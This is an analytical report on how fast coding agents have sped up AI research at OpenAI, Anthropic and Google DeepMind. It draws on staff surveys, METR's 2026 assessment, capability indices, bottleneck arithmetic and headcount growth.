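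Only part of those weeks was an adjustment lag. During the two-week pause, the affected training would have stopped even if every team had rebuilt its workflow immediately. OpenAI doesn't separate the time when researchers weren't allowed to work from the time when they were allowed to but weren't ready, and adapting faster would shorten only the second.

Even so, lags of this kind could add up at a lab. If a lab tightened security twice a year, and the affected teams worked at half speed for four weeks each time, they would lose the equivalent of four full weeks of work a year. That would cut a 20 percent gain from agents to about 11 percent. The loss would probably be larger for the teams that had reorganized most thoroughly, because more of their routine would depend on what agents are allowed to do.

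Other companies also face security delays, but mostly before their engineers can use an agent at all, as at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. OpenAI's researchers skip most of that wait, but they work with models whose dangers nobody has fully assessed. In the summer of 2026, they had to stop and rebuild after they had come to depend on those models.

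## Anthropic, from the 2025 staff survey to METR's 2026 assessment

OpenAI's figures don't show when agents began to raise its final output. We can roughly date Anthropic's adjustment to Claude Code, because the company surveyed its staff in 2025 and METR, the outside group that ran the developer trials, examined it for eleven weeks in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

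| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Staff are using Claude Code, and Anthropic releases a preview to the public |
| May 2025 | Anthropic makes Claude Code generally available |
| August 2025 | Anthropic surveys its engineers and researchers |
| After October 2025 | Anthropic's capability index starts to rise faster |
| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic publishes its second risk report |
| November 5, 2026 | METR publishes its assessment |

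The date of first internal use is approximate. Anthropic has analyzed staff sessions from February 2025, but some staff probably used the tool earlier. Before coding agents, staff mostly asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the answers into a text editor, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

### The August 2025 staff study

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work and were 50 percent more productive because of it. They recalled using it in 28 percent of their work a year earlier, with a 20 percent productivity gain.

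Both productivity figures compare working with Claude to working without it. Someone who would have done 100 units of work without Claude therefore went from doing 120 with it to doing 150, a rise of 25 percent in a year.

Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, such as building data dashboards, writing documentation and trying out speculative ideas. That is about 16 percent of all their work (0.27 × 0.59), or 24 of the 150 units. If those 24 units had been worthless, the gain from Claude would have been 26 percent instead of 50. They were presumably worth something, but less than the work people would have done anyway.

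The transcripts show staff handing larger tasks to Claude Code. Between February and August, the longest run of actions it took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 in the average transcript, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions spent on new features rose from 14 to 37 percent, and the share spent on design or planning rose from 1 to 10 percent. Anthropic also released better models during those six months, so the transcripts don't show how much of the change came from people learning to delegate.

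By August, some employees' jobs had changed. One took 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude instead of colleagues, much as OpenAI's researchers later stopped going to office hours. Another estimated that more than 70 percent of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. But about half of those interviewed said their teams collaborated as before, and more than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Claude was in general use among Anthropic's technical staff, but they had only begun to reorganize their work around it.

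Anthropic also reported that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67 percent when its engineering organization adopted Claude Code. The figure is close to the 70 percent OpenAI announced for Codex and is equally weak evidence of finished work.

### Why the self-reports may be too high

Staff who liked Claude, or had strong opinions about it, were probably more likely to answer the survey. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels, and another 64 by messaging 207 people directly. The responses weren't anonymous, so some people may have given the answers they thought their employer wanted.

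The figures for a year earlier depend on respondents' memory. They are also coarse, because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose a 20-point band, such as 20 to 40 percent. Someone whose use rose from 39 to 41 percent would have moved up a whole band.

Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic replied that its staff avoid delegating the kinds of task that caused trouble there, such as work in large, complicated codebases they already know well. This explanation is plausible, but some of Anthropic's own respondents spent considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

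Later self-reports were far higher. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a comment on an Anthropic model report in which heavy users put their typical gain at twofold. By March 2026, the median answer in an Anthropic survey was fourfold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October, employees voting with emoji in informal polls said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

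Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The article calls this very unlikely. People who answer "four times" may be thinking only of the tasks they give to Claude.

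METR (2026) had already criticized one of Anthropic's surveys in a May 2026 review of the company's first risk report. It said the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

### How eight times the code can mean less than twice the progress

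Tom's Hardware reported that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged. That share does not mean that engineers had become five times as productive. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines a day by hand starts asking an agent for another 400 lines of charts and small tools. AI now writes 80 percent of the code, but the engineer's original work goes no faster.

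In an exchange published by Redwood Research, one participant guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Another objected that engineers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of what they merge. The objection is fair about bugs, but the code they merge can be well written and still unimportant.

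Anthropic's figures on code volume have the same problem. Its staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before coding agents, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how large the true gain might be. Suppose researchers spent a share *β* of their time on coding before AI, their code output has since grown by a factor *M*, and AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. In a standard economic model, their total output then grows by the factor

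$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, so the whole lab speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, that a lab's research speed grows roughly as *U* to the power 0.55 if its computing power stays the same:

$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77$$

On these assumptions, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output per researcher and 1.8 times the overall speed, though both exponents are rough guesses.

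Kwa found that the estimate of 2.8 hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, people should spend less time coding, so agents must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software companies, an elasticity of 0.25, would implausibly require Anthropic's researchers to code about 270 times faster and spend less than 2 percent of their time on it. Either code and other work are easier to substitute for each other within one researcher's day than along a company's chain of reviews and releases, or much of the additional code is worth less than the old code.

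Kwa takes seriously the possibility that some of the added code has little value. People at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83, the middle of that range, leaves 4.4 times the code and about twice the output per researcher. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

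### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had better evidence than code counts. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work but didn't pay it. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try them.

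The main quantitative evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the AECI's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
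| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it used to make in nearly two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The result also depends on the index's assumption about how much harder the unsolved tasks are than the solved ones. A model's rise from 80 to 90 percent on a benchmark could be a small step or a large one. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of its alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

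METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also rose fairly slowly at Anthropic for a while before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later acceleration.

All this concerns well-specified tasks, where someone can check the answer. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could accept METR's figure and still doubt that open-ended research had sped up as much.

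METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR's team wasn't unanimous about the size of the acceleration.

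Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The redactions affect the 80 percent guess most. Readers can see the trend in the index but have to trust METR on much of the evidence about its cause. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

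### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April, it said that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of two, mostly in engineering and not in judging what to research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August 14 risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Given such wide uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible.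 The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold.

The risk report covered February to July 2026 and rated the risk from automated research as "low". A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company was less sure of this than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests of research ability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

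Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the scores of public models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable class of model, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He argues that the newest unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic model report. METR also thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

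### From general use to faster progress

The shortest estimate of Anthropic's lag accepts the dates as given. If Claude's share of work grew steadily from 28 to 59 percent over the year before the survey, it passed half in about May 2025. The index started rising faster after October. The lag from general use to measured output would then be about half a year, or as little as two months if we count from the survey. Netflix took years to get as far with the cloud, and HP's firmware group took three years to report its savings.

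This estimate is probably too short, because other factors played a large role in the late-2025 acceleration. We can test METR's view by applying the same two formulas to Anthropic's code figures, which Kwa gives for three quarters. The results give a rough idea of what agents could have contributed.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with before agents | Implied output per researcher | Implied research speed |
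|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 (Q1) | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 (Q2) | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

In late 2025, agents would have made research about 1.3 times as fast, well below the 1.9 in METR's main analysis. Even that may be too high, since some of the code was padding. Progress in late 2025 also came partly from work done that summer, when staff reported being 50 percent more productive. If they were right, the same formula gives a speed-up of only 1.25. These calculations support METR's view, although AI might also have helped with work that doesn't show up in code.

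The implied speed-up of 1.8 by spring 2026 is close to METR's estimate for October. If the index rose 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The match is encouraging, but both calculations rest on guesses.

The output gain from AI therefore probably became large in the first half of 2026, and METR thought AI was the main cause by October. The lag from general use to a clear effect on output was between about five and fourteen months counting from the August 2025 survey, or three months longer counting from May 2025. That is still quick by historical standards, but it is only the time until output rose substantially. Anthropic may be far from getting most of the benefit its agents can give.

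Part of the delay was due to the lack of a better tool. Code per person more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when staff began using Mythos Preview. A company that needed years to learn each new model could not have responded so fast. Anthropic's staff had already spent about a year learning to delegate to agents, so they could apply the same habits to a better model. But OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters switched to Codex just as abruptly in 2026, with much less practice.

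### Cotra's reading and a more cautious one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The week METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already has. Cotra now works at METR, but she didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

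In her summary of the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research. METR's 80 percent guess easily meets the plausibility condition, and its central estimate of about two meets, or very nearly meets, the condition on the rate of progress.

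The weak point is the comparison with the *fastest* earlier rate. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20 percent above the average for that period, double the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest rate (2 ÷ 1.2). The policy also refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks. Cotra may well be right, particularly since expecting a doubling is enough, but METR's public figures don't settle the question.

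She also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

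EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) is more cautious about the same assessment, stressing that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Capability trends have accelerated for other reasons before. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. Google DeepMind, whose staff also use agents heavily, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026.

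It is hard to argue that agents have done nothing for Anthropic's output, which is the strongest form of the cautious reading. Its researchers describe running experiments they would once have skipped, and even a heavily discounted count of its code implies a sizeable gain. But the gain may not compound. If much of the acceleration came from staff learning to use agents and reorganizing their work, progress should settle at a faster rate once they finish. If better models keep making research faster, as in Cotra's extrapolation, the index should climb more steeply in 2027 than it did in 2026.

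## Google DeepMind's finding of no overall speed-up

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released with the Argon model in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind, meaning no clear rise in the overall rate of progress. It also found that AI was taking over some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Three weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic, by contrast, was progressing at about twice its earlier pace.

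DeepMind shares most of the advantages of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its finding of no overall speed-up is some evidence against the view that every lab adjusts quickly.

### Heavy use, close supervision

AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024 and half by the fall of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. On April 22, 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai put the share at 75 percent. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that engineers still had to approve this code. Pichai's figure covers all of Google, including teams that do no AI research, so it is only indirect evidence about DeepMind's researchers.

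The October report put AI's share of production code at over 75 percent, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That share seems little higher than in April, but changes with heavy AI involvement (about 75 percent, presumably as a minimum) rose from about 44 percent of all code changes in April to 91 percent in September.

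However, about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If this figure and the 91 percent that were heavily AI-written describe the same set of changes, at least 79 percent fit both descriptions (91 + 88 − 100). AI was plainly in general use at Google, but most engineers were working alongside it rather than handing over whole tasks.

CSET describes a debate between people who see AI's role in research as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A lab where only 12 percent of changes go through without repeated human help is still closer to the second description, although that share could grow quickly.

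### How large a speed-up the index could miss

Google judged the overall rate of progress partly by an internal capability index, which had risen steadily (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

Such an index has to put models on one scale even though they took tests of different difficulty. In the standard method, which Epoch AI uses for its public index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

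$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, and *C* is the model's place on the index.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1. A model at 150 scores 50 percent, one at 160 scores 73 percent, and one at 180 scores 95 percent. A lucky rise from 50 to 51 percent increases a model's estimated capability by 0.4 points, while a lucky rise from 95 to 96 percent increases it by 2.3 points, nearly six times as much. The index is therefore least precise for the strongest models, unless the lab keeps adding harder tests.

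To see what a steady trend rules out, suppose the index normally rises *r* points a year and agents multiply that rate by *k* for *T* years. The newest model then ends up (*k* − 1)*rT* points above the old trend. If the margin of error is *e* points, the smallest speed-up that would stand out is

$$k_{\min} = 1 + \frac{e}{rT}$$

Epoch AI's public index can stand in for Google's. It has risen 14 points a year, and a single model's score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Scores also vary around any trend because some models are larger or come out sooner after training. If scores typically differ from the trend by 2 points, the margin grows to about 4.1 points.

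| Time since agents began to speed up research | Smallest visible speed-up, score error only | Smallest visible speed-up, with scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

By this rough estimate, DeepMind's index would have shown a doubling of research speed that had lasted a year, but it could easily have missed research running 30 or 40 percent faster since the spring. A speed-up also takes time to affect the index, because an idea that a researcher tests in August can't improve a model whose training ended in July.

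Averaging over several models would narrow the margin, but Google had few large ones to average. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was the company's first proprietary model in over seven months that was bigger than its fast, cheap Flash class. On Artificial Analysis' own index, which uses a different scale, Argon scored 53, against 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the previous large model. The 23-point gain between the two large models gives only one rate of progress, which isn't enough to tell whether progress has accelerated. Argon also only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a lab that is catching up can improve quickly by adopting methods that its rivals have already shown to work.

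Argon scored above the trend, so Google's conclusion also depends on its explanation for the extra points. More computing power is a plausible explanation, but a lab that buys chips and adopts agents in the same year can't use the index alone to separate their effects.

### Kavukcuoglu's statement in November

Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International explains that he meant AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors. According to the Arabic version of the interview, *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves* (Morris, 2026), he credited it with both the jump in capability and the faster pace of releases.

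The two accounts cover somewhat different periods, but that can't explain much of the difference between them. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, three of them after the safety report. The releases were so close together that Google was almost certainly developing the later models while it was writing the report. The four releases also needn't represent four times as much research, because according to Morris, the models are versions of one family, tuned for different mixtures of speed and depth.

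Kavukcuoglu and the safety report also addressed different questions. AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before. Suppose a lab's index used to rise 14 points a year, but gains have become harder, and without agents it would now rise only 9. If agents supply the other 5 points, they account for more than a third of the lab's progress, and the index still rises 14 points a year.

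This reconciles most, but not all, of what he said with the report. Kavukcuoglu was explaining a jump, and Google had attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organization. Elsewhere in the interview he came closer to the report, denying that the lab had become good overnight and saying that investments it chose six or seven months earlier had produced results one by one. The lab therefore made those choices in about April or May 2026, when heavily AI-written changes were still a minority. The accounts differ mainly on how much AI contributed to the recent jump, and neither includes a figure for it.

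Incentives may have shaped both accounts. A finding of strong acceleration in a safety report would have made Argon look riskier and invited scrutiny. Kavukcuoglu was speaking a month after Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day because investors disliked its AI spending plans. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. An executive in that position benefits from making progress sound self-reinforcing. The safety report deserves more weight on this question because it at least compared progress with an earlier trend.

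### An unfinished adjustment

DeepMind may not have had time to reorganize. Its engineers moved to heavily AI-written changes during the summer of 2026, so a model released in October could reflect little of what they learned. At Anthropic, the lag between general use and a clear effect on output was probably five to 18 months. If Google's lag started in the fall of 2025, when AI was writing half of its code, a similar lag would end between early 2026 and the spring of 2027.

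Google could still gain speed by reducing the 88 percent of changes in which the agent needs repeated guidance. Suppose each of those changes takes an engineer four hours, while a change the agent makes alone takes one hour to review. The average is then about 3.6 hours. If half the changes needed only a review, the average would fall to 2.5 hours, and each engineer could finish about 45 percent more changes in the same time.

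Getting there requires work on the code as well as better agents. In its DORA survey, Google Cloud (2025) found that AI helped teams that got fast feedback on their changes and had loosely coupled systems, where people could change one part without disturbing the others. Teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes saw little or no benefit.

Google has both kinds of system. Its Chrome browser draws on 40 million lines of code, including an old folder of about 6 million lines in which basic webpage handling was entangled with everything else. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), the Chrome team used Argon to separate the two and did months of restructuring in weeks. This restructuring is a complementary investment, and an agent did much of the work. Google once needed about five years to get its teams writing automated tests, so such help could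 shorten the lag considerably.

Google's engineers may also have been waiting for a better agent. The Decoder reported that some DeepMind employees had permission to use Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that Google's own tools didn't always suit them. Engineers who used Argon in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, submitted over 35 percent more agent-written code changes and withdrew nearly a third fewer. The keenest engineers may have switched first, and a submitted change isn't a finished product. Still, gains that large from one new model would be surprising if Google had already got most of the benefit agents could give.

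### Bottlenecks that reorganizing doesn't remove

Even a perfectly organized lab has to wait for its experiments to run. Suppose a researcher spends 5 days writing an experiment and 15 days waiting for the training run. If agents cut the writing to 1 day, each cycle takes 16 days instead of 20, so research goes 25 percent faster. If agents wrote the code instantly, research would go 33 percent faster, and further improvements in coding wouldn't help. A 33 percent speed-up is too small for the index to show reliably within six months.

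Google's researchers compete for chips. According to Morris, part of Kavukcuoglu's job is to help settle disputes over scarce resources, especially TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. He denied that this was a zero-sum contest.

Checking ideas could be another bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on AI agents in science, argues that validation becomes the constraint once agents can produce large numbers of hypotheses. The essay is about science in general, but the problem also applies to AI research, where an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at full size can take thousands of chips.

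Both bottlenecks can be eased somewhat. Google reports that Argon made a small open model, Gemma 4 E2B, run 2.85 times as fast. If a lab used a third of its chips to run models, and agents sped up all of that work by the same factor, they would free about 22 percent of the lab's chips for other uses. The gain would probably be much smaller for large models that engineers have already tuned for years.

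Anthropic is a bigger problem for this explanation because it also has to run and check experiments. METR's estimate for Anthropic is uncertain, and Lorica stresses how much it changes with the method. But if the doubling is real and AI caused most of it, computing power and validation can't be holding every lab to its old pace. DeepMind might have a worse bottleneck, such as how Google divides chips between research and products. Google could change that by reorganizing, so the bottleneck would count as part of an unfinished adjustment.

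### Insensitive measures of progress and inflated measures of use

It is also possible that research at DeepMind had already sped up moderately and the index couldn't show it, because a gain of 30 percent over half a year would fall within the margin of error. A large, lasting speed-up would fall outside that margin, however.

Measures of use have the opposite fault because they also count AI-written code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand, as at Anthropic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to measure how much more value AI helped them create rather than how much time it saved, since the two can differ when AI changes which tasks people do.

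The share of DeepMind's code written by AI overstates how much AI helps, and the index understates it, so the gap between use and benefit may be smaller than it appears from the two figures. Most likely, agents had sped up DeepMind's research modestly by October 2026 and the lab still had much of its adjusting to do.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Evidence | Unfinished adjustment | Lasting bottleneck | Insensitive index |
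|---|---|---|---|
| Research output over a year with the same agent | Keeps rising | Levels off early | Already higher than before agents |
| Help with reorganizing, but no extra chips | Large gain | Little gain | No clear prediction |
| Extra chips, but no help with reorganizing | Little gain | Large gain if chips are the bottleneck | No clear prediction |
| Trend for 2026, recalculated later with more models and harder tests | Still straight | Still straight | Bends upward |

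A lab could test several of these predictions at once. Google might take 40 research teams and randomly give ten of them extra chips, ten of them engineers to rebuild their workflow, ten both, and ten neither. After six months, it could compare how far each group had cut the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. If teams gained only when they got both, DeepMind would still need to adjust its workflow, and a shortage of chips would limit its gains even after it did. Teams share code and ideas, so some of the benefit would reach the comparison group and make the differences look too small.

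Google could find out sooner whether people or chips are the constraint by checking records it probably already keeps. If finished experiments sit for days before anyone reads the results, the constraint is people, and reorganizing could help. If experiments are ready to run but wait days for chips, faster coding will only lengthen the queue.

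## Headcount growth and the cost of reorganizing work

Frontier labs no longer have the small size that made it reasonable in 2023 to expect them to adjust quickly. Anthropic began that year with fewer than 100 people. OpenAI had around 3,000 by the time its staff took up Codex, and Anthropic has since grown larger than that.

### How large the labs have become

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
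| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| May 2024 | Just over 1,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | – | About 940 |
| June 2025 | Over 3,000 | – |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | – |
| September 2026 | – | About 5,300 |

The 2023 figures come from Pasricha in the newsletter *Pro Weekly*. The next two OpenAI figures come from the engineer Calvin French-Owen's account of his year there, which Gizmodo summarized in *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. The March figure comes from a Financial Times report, which Reuters relayed in *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026, FT reports* (2026). Anthropic gave its last two figures in its registration filing for a stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

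Anthropic's workforce grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, doubling about every eight months. In November 2024, chief executive Dario Amodei had said the company was deliberately hiring more slowly to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research, but the slowdown evidently didn't last.

Google DeepMind has several thousand staff, but its own headcount is a poor measure of how many people have to agree to a change, because it shares chips and code with the rest of Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024.

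These totals don't separate researchers from lawyers and salespeople. OpenAI planned to spread most of its 2026 hires across product development, engineering, research and sales, and it was also recruiting specialists to help businesses use its tools. Its research staff may therefore have grown more slowly than the company as a whole. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a total staff far larger than the 200 to 300 engineers Netflix had when it moved to the cloud, and larger than the group of 4,000 engineers who worked on Windows.

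### Newcomers and late projects

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from colleagues who would otherwise be working, and a larger team spends more time communicating.

If ten programmers have 20 person-months of work left, they will finish in two months. Suppose their manager adds five people, and each needs a month of full-time teaching from one of the ten. Only five programmers then work on the project in the first month, which leaves 15 person-months of work for 15 people in the second. The project still takes two months, and any extra meetings will make it late. With 60 person-months left, the same five newcomers would shorten the project from six months to less than five.

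Brooks's law therefore applies mainly when time is short. Labs replace their models every few months, so they often face short deadlines. A new way of working can stay useful for much longer, so a lab willing to miss one deadline may well gain from hiring people to help introduce it.

The share of its capacity that a company loses while training new staff depends on how fast it grows rather than how large it is. At Anthropic's average growth rate since 2024, about 22 percent of its staff would have been there for less than three months, even if nobody left. If newcomers do half a normal job in those months and each takes up a fifth of a colleague's time, the company loses about 15 percent of its capacity. A firm that grows 10 percent a year would lose less than 2 percent. These assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that a lab could recover a good deal of working time by hiring more slowly.

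### Why coordination need not grow with the square of headcount

The cost of communication does depend on size. Among *n* people, the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A company of 200 has 19,900 pairs of employees, and one of 4,000 has about 8 million, so 20 times the staff means about 400 times as many pairs. Anthropic went from about 441,000 pairs at the end of 2024 to 14 million in September 2026.

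Hardly anyone at Anthropic needs to talk to all 5,299 colleagues, so these numbers greatly overstate the work of coordinating. Brooks saw dividing up the work as the way to limit communication. If the company had 530 teams of ten, each of which depended on five other teams, it would have 23,850 pairs of people within teams and 1,325 links between teams. That is 4.75 connections per person, the same as in a company of 940 people organized the same way. Growth makes coordination harder only if each team comes to depend on more teams, or if more people have to agree on a single decision.

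AI research is easy to divide among teams at some stages and hard at others. According to French-Owen, quoted in Willison (2025), most ideas for training large models at OpenAI start as small experiments, and researchers put the promising ones into a bigger training run, where unexpected problems appear. A hundred teams can run separate experiments without much contact. But their improvements have to work together in the same model, and more teams produce more improvements to reconcile.

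Studies of open-source software have reached opposite results on whether contributors produce more in larger teams. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that output per contributor rose as projects grew. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, examined 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that it fell. The second result matches most earlier research, but open-source projects differ from companies because volunteers come and go. A popular project attracts many people who contribute once, which lowers average output even if everyone else works as fast as before.

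Output per engineer doesn't necessarily fall as a company adds engineers. On Facebook's mobile apps, it stayed constant while the teams grew fifteenfold, though Facebook was also improving its release tools.

### French-Owen's year at OpenAI

French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left in June 2025. After one year, he had been there longer than about 70 percent of his colleagues. According to *A former OpenAI engineer describes what it's really like to work there*, he wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly," including communication, reporting lines, hiring and how the company shipped products.

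Different teams built the same things. He saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues or running agent loops, in which a model acts, receives the result and acts again. He called the main shared program "a bit of a dumping ground". It often broke or ran slowly, although senior engineering managers were working on this.

OpenAI did little central planning. When French-Owen asked about the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one. A few people would start a project without asking permission, and others joined if it looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one. Staff discussed nearly everything on Slack, and he received about ten emails in his time there.

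A team of 17 people built the launched version in seven weeks, according to *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025). A team that size has 136 possible pairs of colleagues, while OpenAI's 3,000 employees made about 4.5 million. So a large lab can still let a small team work at a start-up's pace. But part of that pace came from overtime, as the team worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and on weekends.

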